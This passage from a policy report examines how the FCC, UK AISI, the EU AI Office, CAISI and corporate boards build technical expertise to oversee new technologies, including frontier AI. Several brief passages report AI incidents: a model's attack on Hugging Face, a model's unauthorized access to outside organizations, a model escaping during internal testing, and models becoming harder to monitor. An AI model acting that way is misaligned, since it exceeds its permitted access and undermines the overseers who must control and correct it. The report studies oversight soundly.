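Kwerel also looked for a first sale big enough to matter but small enough that failure would not be a disaster. He chose ten nationwide paging licenses, and a Caltech student helped develop a way to run the auction by hand if the software failed. *Money Out of Thin Air* reports that the auction lasted five days and raised $617 million. The decision was "corrigible" in Collingridge's sense, since the FCC would have noticed a mistake quickly and could have changed the design for the much larger sales that followed.

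The agency still had problems with its auctions. In its second, of licenses for interactive television, it used a simpler method, and 27 of the 178 winners had defaulted by late September. Kwerel says that once the FCC had working software and a staff to run it, his colleagues strongly resisted his attempts to introduce bids on packages of licenses. Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design* cites critics who say the agency sometimes tried rule changes in live auctions without testing them first.

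### Losing engineers a few at a time

The FCC had 720 engineers in 1948 and fewer than 300 in 2010, according to a report in The Hill quoted in McGarty's *Competence at the FCC* (2010). That is a fall of 62%, but it averages only about 1.6% a year, or a handful of engineers. The totals are also a poor measure of how much engineering judgment the agency lost, because they don't show what the engineers did. Some of the work in 1948 was probably routine.

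GAO's *FCC Management* (2009) reports that from fiscal year 2003 to 2008, the number of engineers at the FCC fell by 10%, from 310 to 280, and the number of economists by 14%, from 63 to 54. The rest of the staff shrank at a similar rate, so engineers and economists remained about the same share of the agency. But they had more to understand, because phone, cable and wireless companies were starting to offer the same services over the same networks.

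The number of engineers had risen slightly since 2006, but the agency was replacing experienced people with beginners. It hired 53 engineers in fiscal years 2007 and 2008, 43 of them at entry level, while 30 retired. It hired no economists in those years, although two thirds of its supervisory economists would be eligible to retire by 2011.

Low pay and late budgets both made it hard for the FCC to hire. New economists look for jobs at the American Economic Association's annual meeting, but for at least four years in a row, the FCC office that wanted to hire them did not get its hiring money in time for the meeting. The agency's workforce plan also had no targets for the expertise it needed, so nobody could tell how far short it was.

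GAO could not say how much these losses had harmed the FCC's work. In a 2008 survey, 75% of FCC staff said their colleagues had the skills to do the job, about the same share as in the rest of the government. The FCC's managing director denied that the agency had trouble recruiting top candidates, according to Government Executive's *Report says size of FCC staff decreased steadily during past decade*. But an FCC official told GAO that the bureaus that draft rules had fewer experienced engineers, so more work was going to the central engineering office. The official said that more engineers would speed up the bureaus' analysis.

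### Who hears the experts

The FCC's engineers also rarely held senior management posts. The consulting firm WIK-Consult compared ten national telecoms regulators and found that the 23 senior FCC managers it studied were 22 lawyers and one engineer. The FCC then had 268 engineers, 55 economists and 542 lawyers, according to Marcus's *Report on Staff Professions in National Telecom Regulatory Agencies*. Engineers therefore made up 31% of the staff in these three professions but only 4% of the senior managers.

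WIK found this imbalance striking, but comparisons of total staff across the ten regulators are less useful. Canada's regulator had only seven engineers, for example, because another part of the government handled most radio spectrum policy. Marcus recalls that few engineers held policy jobs at the FCC even when they were its largest profession. Hiring more engineers would therefore not necessarily have given them more influence.

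The FCC's economists had a similar problem, which the agency tried to fix in 2018. *Reorganization of Economists at the FCC* (Ellig, Leighton and McHenry, 2025) describes how most of the agency's roughly 60 economists had worked, usually under lawyers, in bureaus that wrote rules for particular industries. If an economist disagreed with a draft rule, the bureau settled the matter internally and sent the commissioners a single recommendation, so the commissioners might never learn of the objection.

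Ajit Pai, then the FCC's chairman, proposed a separate economics office in April 2017, and the Office of Economics and Analytics opened 20 months later. Economists now manage most of the FCC's other economists and decide how to evaluate their work. The office reviews proposed rules before their release and must prepare a cost-benefit analysis of any rule with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million. The commissioners learn from a cover memo whether an item raises significant economic issues and whether the office thinks the draft handles them well.

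In its first year, the office reviewed everything that came to a vote, even simple items such as a fine for failing to light a radio tower. Other staff were sometimes surprised to learn that their work involved economics, so if they had chosen which items to send, they would have missed some that mattered. The economists could later agree with each bureau on which kinds of items needed only a quick check. An AI regulator could start the same way, by having its technical staff look at every decision until they know which kinds need their review.

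The new office gave economists a reliable way to reach the commissioners, and one economist said in 2019, "Now I'm much freer to speak my own mind." But Ellig and colleagues, one of whom works in the office, do not compare the FCC's decisions before and after the change. Their study shows that an agency can make sure its leaders hear expert advice, but not that the leaders then make better decisions. A separate office can also become isolated, so the FCC tried to involve its economists from the start of work on each rule.

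Even a well-placed office depends on the head of the agency. GAO found in 2009 that some FCC chairmen had restricted the other commissioners' access to staff analyses. If an AI regulator has several decision-makers, its rules should let all of them see the testers' own report.

### Staffing in 2026 and Britain's online safety law

The FCC is still shrinking. It had 2,015 employees in 2003 and 1,404 when it asked Congress to fund 1,294 for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to The Desk's *FCC to cut jobs at media, enforcement offices* (2026). That request would leave staffing 36% below its 2003 level. The number of engineers may have fallen less, since Ellig and colleagues put it at about 300, but that rounded figure predates the latest cuts. The agency also plans to spend $15 million on AI to make its work more efficient, but it will still need people who can tell when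 the AI is wrong.

Britain's telecoms and broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, has recently had to learn a new subject. The government named it in 2020 as the future regulator of online safety, which gave it time to prepare before the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. The act makes Ofcom responsible for how social media and other online services deal with harmful content. Ofcom could enforce the first main duties, on illegal content, from March 2025, and it announced its first fine under the act that October, about two years after the law passed. It fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information, so the fine is little evidence of how well Ofcom can judge a company's safety systems.

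### Why the FCC learned auctions but lost engineers

Money and a deadline made the auctions urgent. Kwerel thinks Congress authorized them mainly because it needed revenue, and he credits Hundt with committing enormous resources to the first one. Replacing a retired engineer has no such deadline, and the agency may not notice the loss for years. The FCC could also borrow auction theorists because it needed them for only one project, but it needs engineers permanently, for problems that nobody can list in advance.

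The auction was also unusually easy to test, because the experimenters had decided in advance what each license was worth to each bidder. AI overseers rarely know the right answer when they test a new model. They could come closer to the FCC's situation by asking specialists to plant a known flaw in a model and checking whether the overseers' test finds it.

What the FCC learned about auctions also lasted. By 2022 it had held 107 auctions and raised more than $200 billion, and its 1994 design had become a model for other countries. An AI regulator could give a small team a year to design a good test for one dangerous capability, but the test might soon become inadequate as models improved. The regulator would then have to design another, and each time it would need permanent staff who, like Kwerel, already knew enough to recognize a good proposal from outside.

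## What the first AI oversight bodies have managed

When governments decided in 2023 that they needed to judge frontier AI models, few had anyone like Evan Kwerel on staff, so they set up new bodies. The three that have accomplished the most are UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing center that Paul Christiano still advises. The American body started as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It was called CAISI during most of the events relevant here.

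Most of the British and European figures in the table come from UK AISI's own pages and from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in September 2025. The American budget figure comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, and from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

| | UK AISI | EU AI Office | CAISI |
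|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | 2024 | 2023 |
| Budget | £100 million to start with, now £66 million a year | €46.5 million | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with a loan |
| Staff | About 250, including 90 technical (August 2025) | More than 125 (September 2025), more than 140 (mid-2026) | No official figure |
| Technical pay | £65,000–£145,000 | About $55,000–$120,000, with little tax | Up to about $195,000 on the normal scale |
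| Nationality | Almost any, for technical jobs | EU citizens | Normally US citizens |
| Time to hire | No public figure | Several months | No public figure |
| Legal power over developers | None | Can demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines | None |
| Early output | Joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the US (2024) | Code of practice (2025), first formal requests to developers (2026) | Joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the UK (2024) |

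The joint test appears in the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a wiki page with a machine-written summary. If the page is right, both institutes were testing a leading model within about a year of their founding.

### Hiring in London

The British government created a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and launched it as an institute, now known as UK AISI, at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit that November. By August 2025 the institute had about 90 technical staff, and it now reports more than 100. From its launch to August 2025, it gained about four technical staff a month on net, or slightly fewer if those the taskforce had already hired are excluded. For comparison, a year after Congress let the FDA charge fees, the agency's drug center had eight fewer employees.

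Money helped UK AISI recruit researchers. Its job advertisement, *Expression of Interest*, splits each technical salary into a base and a "technical allowance." At the lowest level, the base is £39,850 and the allowance is at least £25,150. At the highest, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, which almost doubles the salary. The two highest levels have the same base and differ only in the allowance.

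The allowance also costs the government less than an equal rise in base pay would, because the employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of base pay alone. For someone at the top level, that is about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the contribution were based on the whole salary.

UK AISI still can't match the pay at the companies it tests. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that senior technical staff in leading AI companies' European offices can earn $241,000 to $422,000, excluding shares. UK AISI instead tries to attract the policy-motivated people Gailmard and Patty call "zealots" by advertising influence on government, access to unreleased models and the freedom to publish.

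Several of its leaders came from AI companies. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team, and Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to join. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was the chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Hiring from the companies is quick, but it carries the same risk of favoring a past employer that Kubic and colleagues found among SEC accountants.

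UK AISI also takes secondees, but it doesn't publish how many it takes or how many staff leave. Some senior people have left. Its careers page lists Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as a former research director.

The institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, which is a big advantage in a field with so few specialists. But some jobs need security clearance, which according to UK AISI usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level. A researcher who arrives from California may therefore be able to test a model right away but have to wait years to do the most sensitive work.

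### Hiring in Brussels

The AI Office hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. In September 2025 it had more than 125 staff in total and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, to reach about 160. It seems to have missed that target. In mid-2026 the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

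Only about half of the office's staff enforce the AI Act, and some of its six units promote AI rather than police it. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the regulation and safety units had 71 people between them when the enforcement powers began. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the safety unit at 36, although the Commission had told Parliament that the unit had more than 40. Some people may have left, or the two counts may include different jobs.

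Low pay is one reason for the slow growth. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for the office's senior technical jobs at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at UK AISI. The low tax on EU salaries narrows that gap. The office also has fewer candidates to choose from, because it can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Many Europeans with the right skills have moved to the United States or London.

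Hiring itself takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Transformer. Senior posts can take much longer. Applications for a lead scientific adviser, who would help the office test models, closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following September. By the end of July 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. If the search took the full 19 months, AI time horizons grew about 20-fold in that time, by METR's estimate.

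The next recruits will also arrive slowly. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 posts during 2027, if the budget allows. Applicants need two EU languages and must pass the EU's selection test. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six. Applications closed on 8 September 2026, so successful applicants will have waited about four to sixteen months. AI time horizons would double roughly once in four months and nearly four times in sixteen.

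Even if the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 that the units needed at least 200. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. Some of the 40 new hires will be lawyers, paralegals and administrators.

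The Commission can get some of the expertise it lacks from outside experts. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported on 2 June 2026 that the Commission had appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms. The panel advises on how to test and classify models. It can also formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which gives the office grounds to evaluate the model. The office can appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation.

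The panel's sixty experts outnumber the whole safety unit, and their two-year terms suit a subject in which knowledge goes out of date quickly. But the panel started only two months before the enforcement powers did and had met once by the end of July. Its members also need someone inside the office who can ask them the right questions and understand the answers, as Kwerel did for the FCC. The safety unit has 36 to 40 people, so the office probably has enough such staff for a few cases at a time.

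### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, only 22 days after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, puts the number of recipients at more than 30.

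Writing to so many companies at once was a sensible start. Lawfare had suggested in May that the office ask everyone who had signed the code of practice how they were keeping to it. It argued that waiting for a specific failure would look reactive. The answers should also let the office compare developers, whereas the FSA's panel could not easily compare Northern Rock with other banks.

The office then turned to the summer's accidents, which included OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites an October Euronews report that the office had sent both companies requests after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. By late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been,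 where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

These are good questions, and the last one shows that an official in Brussels is following the research. A company that gives an incomplete or misleading reply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, the same maximum as for breaching its other duties.

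A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission does not seem to have come close to doing so. In November several campaign groups, including Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market, which suggests that the office had not yet used those powers. Four months is too short a time to call this a failure. The Commission's early cases against online platforms under the Digital Services Act also produced no fines in their first year.

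Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the accidents. Huxiu explains that most of a developer's duties begin when it puts a model on the EU market, and that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before then. A company could therefore argue that a model that escaped during internal testing was outside the law at the time.

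That argument has weaknesses. According to Stan, one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship, and if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe, the duties already applied. The Act also requires a developer to notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the systemic risk threshold. Still, the most serious known incident happened at a stage the law's drafters had not thought much about, and hiring more engineers won't settle what the law means.

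### CAISI's money and departures

CAISI has to judge the models of most of the world's leading developers on the smallest budget of the three. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of what UK AISI gets. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's because it also counted a $10 million loan to CAISI spread over two years.

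Nobody seems to have published CAISI's headcount. Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff, which would put CAISI at about 80 people at most if UK AISI still had around 250. But the Institute for Progress estimates that one technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year including overheads, so CAISI's $15 million budget would pay for only about 43 people, with nothing left for computing. The true figure may be between the two, since other parts of the government may pay some of the staff.

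The White House requested $27 million for CAISI for the 2027 fiscal year, before Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how good AI had become at hacking. The Institute for Progress thinks $26 million would cover only the basics, and that CAISI would need $84 million to carry out all its tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan. A House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most the House's budget rules allowed. In November 2026, the Associated Press still reported CAISI's annual allocation as $10 million.

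CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The director of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then took over as acting head, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Christiano also withdrew from model evaluations.

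The Trump administration was also trying to recruit technologists soon after dismissing others. At a congressional hearing described by PYMNTS, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked how it could attract people to its new US Tech Force after the 2025 firings had made technologists nervous about government work. Members also raised the loss of nearly 500 federal technology employees and a proposed $325 million cut to NIST. The administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed in January that CAISI could use more money, according to FedScoop (2026).

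Federal pay makes hiring harder, though less so than in Brussels. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the normal scale in Washington at about $195,000, which special arrangements can raise to around $250,000. CAISI can also take guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. But a specialist choosing between CAISI and UK AISI would probably worry less about salary than about whether the American job will exist in a year, since no statute protects it.

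No public record seems to show how many of CAISI's technical staff left in 2025 and 2026. According to Transformer, those who remain are widely regarded as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

### What the testers found

The best evidence that hiring led to usable judgment comes from developers' safety reports. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, as Transformer noted. Neither lists any from CAISI. A vulnerability is good evidence because the developer can check it. If the company confirms that UK AISI's testers got past a safeguard, the testers have found something the company had missed or not fixed.

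The comparison is a little unfair to CAISI, because developers decide what goes into these reports and CAISI may have passed on some findings in confidence. But UK AISI's results show that a government team can find real weaknesses in the newest models less than three years after its founding, which is faster than most of the older regulators managed with new subjects.

It is less clear whether UK AISI has changed a release. It says it supports companies' "safety-related decisions," but its account of its work doesn't mention any company delaying or canceling a launch because of its tests. UK AISI has probably had some effect on releases, though, since a company that fixes a weakness before launch has changed its product.

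In 2026 the American government used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, and it delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested one of the blocked models a few days before the block, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But according to Transformer, these results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders. Before 2018, the FCC's economists had a milder form of this problem, because their objections might never reach the commissioners.

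CAISI's most visible work has been on Chinese models. It published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd praised these evaluations for exposing security weaknesses (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He wrote it because the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its results. An executive order that month also gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency the job of secretly measuring frontier models' hacking skills.

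The ban on publishing may have had exceptions. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page links to an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the first reports of the ban. But in November the Associated Press still described the center as no longer publishing its research. Secrecy can be reasonable when a result would help hackers, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether the center's judgment is good, and it may give the testers less reason to be thorough, as with patent examiners.

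Events moved faster than governments in the United States and Europe. According to the Institute for Progress, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is responsible for defending American infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. When the Hugging Face attack became public, the EU's AI Office could not compel OpenAI to explain it because the office's powers did not take effect until days later. By the time Euronews reported the office's questions in October, OpenAI had already launched GPT-6 Astra.

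UK AISI is at least trying to get ahead, by advertising for researchers to prepare to control and investigate AI agents that are more than a year away. The advertisement is undated, so the summer's accidents may have prompted it. Even so, few of the older regulators hired people to work on a problem that did not exist yet.

Tests also go out of date, which makes staffing plans unreliable. When the Institute for Progress estimated CAISI's needs, it assumed that a set of tests could run for many years before needing major changes, so the engineers who built it could move to other work. But METR replaced or enlarged its tasks twice in 2026. If CAISI's tests go out of date at a similar rate, it will need its test builders permanently, and even $84 million may be too little.

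### Testing without enforcing

UK AISI has built technical expertise faster than the AI Office, but total headcount exaggerates the difference. A better comparison is between UK AISI's technical staff and the AI Office's safety unit, which does the most similar work. UK AISI reached about 90 technical staff in 21 months, while the safety unit had around 40 people after roughly two years, not all of them technical. UK AISI still grew more than twice as fast.

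Part of the reason is that UK AISI has no law to enforce. It can choose the most interesting models and risks, while the AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities and must deal with every company the Act covers. The AI Office recently also became responsible for supervising AI products whose maker built the underlying model. Its staff have to keep case files, respect companies' procedural rights and write decisions that will hold up in court. An AI Office engineer who finds a weakness has to help prove a breach, whereas a UK AISI engineer can report it to the developer.

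Companies also have different reasons to cooperate with the two bodies. A developer that lets UK AISI test an unreleased model gets skilled help without risking a British fine. The AI Office could use a developer's answers as evidence against it, so the developer's lawyers will review every answer first. Developers would probably cooperate less willingly with UK AISI if Parliament gave it the power to block a launch. But they can refuse UK AISI access whenever testing becomes inconvenient, and they can no longer lawfully refuse the AI Office.

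UK AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, while Gardhouse and colleagues could not establish how the AI Office would get the computing power to test frontier models. An office that can't run large tests on a model gains much less from the right to inspect it.

The EU could copy some of what worked at UK AISI without changing the AI Act. Raising allowances for technical staff and letting non-citizens fill specialist posts would help, though both would require changes to EU staff rules. The AI Office and UK AISI currently compete for the same people. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from UK AISI to the AI Office's safety unit, but at least two AI Office staff went the other way in 2025.

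## Boards and legislatures: surveys, disclosures and records

UK AISI and the EU's AI Office can hire specialists to do most of their technical work, but boards and legislatures have to decide with the members they have, whom shareholders and voters seldom choose for their knowledge of AI. A director may have to consider a takeover bid and an AI safety report on the same afternoon, and legislators usually deal with an even wider range of subjects.

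Legislators and directors can't study AI for long, so their decisions depend on their advisers and on whether they notice when the advice is poor. Legislators can get advice from people who don't work for the companies being regulated, but directors hear about their company mainly from the managers they are supposed to oversee.

### How much directors say they know

Consultancies and business associations often survey directors about AI. Marks, Abrash and Probst (2025) describe a Deloitte survey in *Governance of AI*. The table gives one result from that survey and one each from Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), BCG's *Split Decisions* and PwC's *Governing what's next* (2026). Most of these organizations sell advice to companies, so they benefit if boards think they need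 help with AI.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, January–February 2025 | 695 people in 56 countries, 84% of them directors | 66% said their board didn't know enough about AI |
| Protiviti and BoardProspects, published March 2026 | 772 directors and executives | 26% of boards discussed AI at every meeting |
| The Conference Board, published April 2026 | 130 executives, mostly at US public companies | 23% called their board highly fluent in AI, and 51% moderately fluent |
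| BCG, 2026 | 274 directors and 351 chief executives | 75% of directors rated their AI knowledge as equal to or better than their peers' |
| PwC, September 2026 | Directors (561 answered a related question) | 71% named AI as the skill their board most needed to strengthen |

The Deloitte and Conference Board figures in this table don't show that boards learned fast, because the two surveys asked different people different questions. About a third of Deloitte's respondents thought their board knew enough in early 2025, while about three quarters of the Conference Board's thought theirs was at least moderately fluent. With only 130 respondents, chance alone could move the 23% by about seven points either way.

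Boards seem to discuss AI more often than before. In Deloitte's survey, 31% of respondents said AI was not on the board's agenda, down from 45% in the previous survey. The full report, Deloitte's *Governance of AI*, reports that 33% of boards discussed it twice a year, 19% once a year and 17% at every meeting. AI changes a lot in six months or a year, so boards that rarely discuss it have much to catch up on each time. A third of the respondents were unhappy with the time their board spent on AI, according to Deloitte's *Progress on AI in the boardroom but room to accelerate*.

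Directors mostly learn about AI in their regular meetings. The Society for Corporate Governance's *AI governance from principles to practices* (2026), which seems to summarize the Conference Board's research, reports that 67% of boards learned through regular board or committee discussions, 49% through briefings from managers or experts, and 42% with help from outside advisers. Fewer took formal courses or recruited AI experts. According to a blog by Currier, Axios reported in April 2026, citing the National Association of Corporate Directors, that 17% of boards had an AI education plan.

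The same Axios article credits McKinsey with a survey in which 66% of directors said their boards had little or no knowledge of AI, and nearly a third said AI was not on the agenda. Both numbers match Deloitte's, so this is probably the same survey credited to a different firm. Readers who see both citations may think the evidence is stronger than it is.

Directors say they need more AI knowledge but give it little weight when they recruit. In PwC's survey, only 27% rated specialist expertise, such as AI or cybersecurity, as very important in a new director, compared with 81% for fit with the board's culture. This may be changing. More than half of the directors wanted to replace a colleague, and the share of them whose main reason was a lack of expertise rose from 21% to 39% in a year.

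### Self-ratings without a test

None of these surveys tested what directors know, and nobody seems to have published such a test. The chief executives in BCG's survey had a lower opinion of their boards than the directors had of themselves. Nearly 40% said their board lacked an informed view of how AI was reshaping growth strategy, and about 60% said it was rushing the company's adoption of AI. Chief executives aren't neutral, since some would like their board to interfere less. It is also possible for 75% of directors to be at least as good as their peers, if most of them know about the same amount.

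Better evidence comes from people who aren't directors. RealKM (2025) summarizes two experiments, with 240 and 452 participants, in which people used AI to solve logic problems from the American law school admission test. They did better with AI's help, but they consistently overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. Solving logic problems is very different from serving on a board, but a director who feels knowledgeable after using a chatbot for a few months should still be wary of that feeling.

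In BCG's survey, about 80% of directors and the same share of chief executives thought new directors should have to show a measurable understanding of how AI can reshape their industry. Boards would need a test to enforce this requirement, and the test would have to cover more than business strategy if the board also has to judge whether an AI system is safe.

### What company filings show

Filings cover companies whose directors would not answer a survey. *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), by ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote their shares, checked the public disclosures of 3,048 US companies. Only 245 (8%) disclosed that their board oversaw AI, and 481 (16%) had at least one director with specialized AI skills.

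Five sectors, including information technology and finance, had 83% of the boards with AI skills. In those sectors, only 128 companies had two or more directors with AI skills, so about two thirds of the boards with any AI expertise relied on one person. Cohen and Levinthal's warning about depending on a single gatekeeper applies to all of those single-expert boards.

Disclosed AI expertise on S&P 500 boards rose only from 1.5% to 2.7% between 2021 and 2025, while technology expertise rose from 20% to 51% and cybersecurity expertise from 15% to 27%, according to the Conference Board. Its press release doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of directors or of companies. The AI figures seem more likely to be percentages of directors, because 2.7% of companies would be only 13 or 14 firms.

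Filings are a weak guide to what a board knows. A director may understand AI without the company mentioning it, or a director's biography may exaggerate their expertise. Companies can also update some disclosures much faster than they can learn. Listing AI as a risk, for example, mostly requires lawyers to add a few paragraphs, and the share of S&P 500 companies that did so rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025.

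### Whether expert directors improve decisions

In 2019, researchers at MIT searched board members' biographies for 275 words and phrases to identify digitally savvy directors, and called a board "digitally savvy" if it had at least three. Of large US-listed companies, 24% had such boards, and these companies did about 30% better than their industry peers on several measures, as Woerner recounts in *Digitally Savvy Boards*. Companies with one or two savvy directors did no better than those with none. One chair recalled that when the board had two savvy directors, they mostly talked to each other, and that adding a third brought digital matters into every discussion.

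The researchers repeated the search in 2024 with the same words. 72% of boards qualified, and their companies no longer did measurably better. They then applied a new list of 162 words, which included AI, to 28,779 directors at 2,788 companies, and 26% of boards qualified. Those boards' companies had an average return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' investment) 10.9 percentage points above the industry average, while the other companies averaged 3.8 points below it.

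This result would be more convincing if the researchers had chosen the new words before finding that the old ones no longer worked. It is also only a correlation. The companies with savvy boards were worth much more than the others, and a successful company can attract directors whom many boards want. The choice of words also matters a lot. MIT found three or more savvy directors on 26% of boards, while ISS found two or more AI specialists on about 4% of the boards in its sample.

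The 2019 list failed, and in five years a background that had set a minority of boards apart became ordinary. The knowledge behind that background hadn't necessarily gone out of date, but boards that stopped recruiting in 2019 would still have lost their lead.

Profit is also a poor measure of how well a board controls risk. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, studied American banks around the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis. They performed slightly better at first but much worse once the crisis began. An earlier summary, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2011), reports that large banks drove these results, and that those whose boards had more expertise entered the crisis with less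 capital to absorb losses.

Minton and colleagues found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked these experts to approve a risky strategy. They suggest two other explanations. Directors have a duty to shareholders, who keep the profits from a successful gamble but can't lose more than they invested. Directors who understand complicated financial products may also feel more comfortable with them.

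In *Impact of Supervisory Board Members’ Professional Background on Banks’ Risk-Taking*, Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015) studied 200 German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009. They found that banks with more financial expertise on the supervisory board took more risk and performed no better. Cooperative banks belong to their members and have no shares on the stock market, so their directors are under less pressure to take risks for shareholders. The first explanation therefore looks incomplete. Froneberg and colleagues suspect that overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on these boards explains the result.

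Banks that planned to take more risk may have looked for directors who understood the products, so expertise may not have caused the risk-taking. But these studies are a good reason not to assume that a knowledgeable board will be cautious. A director who has worked with frontier models for years may be less alarmed by a strange test result than a newcomer, whose alarm may sometimes be justified.

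### The boards of AI companies

OpenAI's board had plenty of AI expertise in 2022, with members including the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Yet Toner says the company launched ChatGPT that November without telling the board in advance, and that she and her colleagues learned about it on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). Three directors were OpenAI executives who presumably knew about the launch, so her complaint is that the outside directors weren't told.

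More seriously, Toner also said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, often gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, leaving directors almost no way to know how well those processes worked, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. OpenAI replied that it was disappointed she kept returning to these issues.

In May 2026, Toner repeated much of this under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She testified that the company routinely failed to tell directors about major developments (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

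Both women voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and lost their seats when he returned a few days later, so they have reason to defend that decision. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that the old one had lost trust in Altman, but had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It was also less obvious when ChatGPT launched than it is now that it deserved the board's attention, because it used technology OpenAI already had and the company presented it as a research preview.

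If their account is roughly right, a course on AI would not have helped these directors, because they lacked information about their own company. Outside directors could get that information by employing staff who report to them, or by talking to safety testers without managers in the room.

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member, and made it independent of management that September. Unlike Toner's board in 2022, the committee hears about launches before they happen. But it still depends on company leaders for information, and much of what went wrong in the summer of 2026 happened between launches. By 11 September, Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, had not commented publicly on those incidents, according to the Ukrainian article *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

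When Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, he wrote that AI companies in general, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) asks outsiders to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." That standard is sensible but hard to apply to the committee itself. Outsiders know about its requests for delays largely because Kolter had to testify in court.

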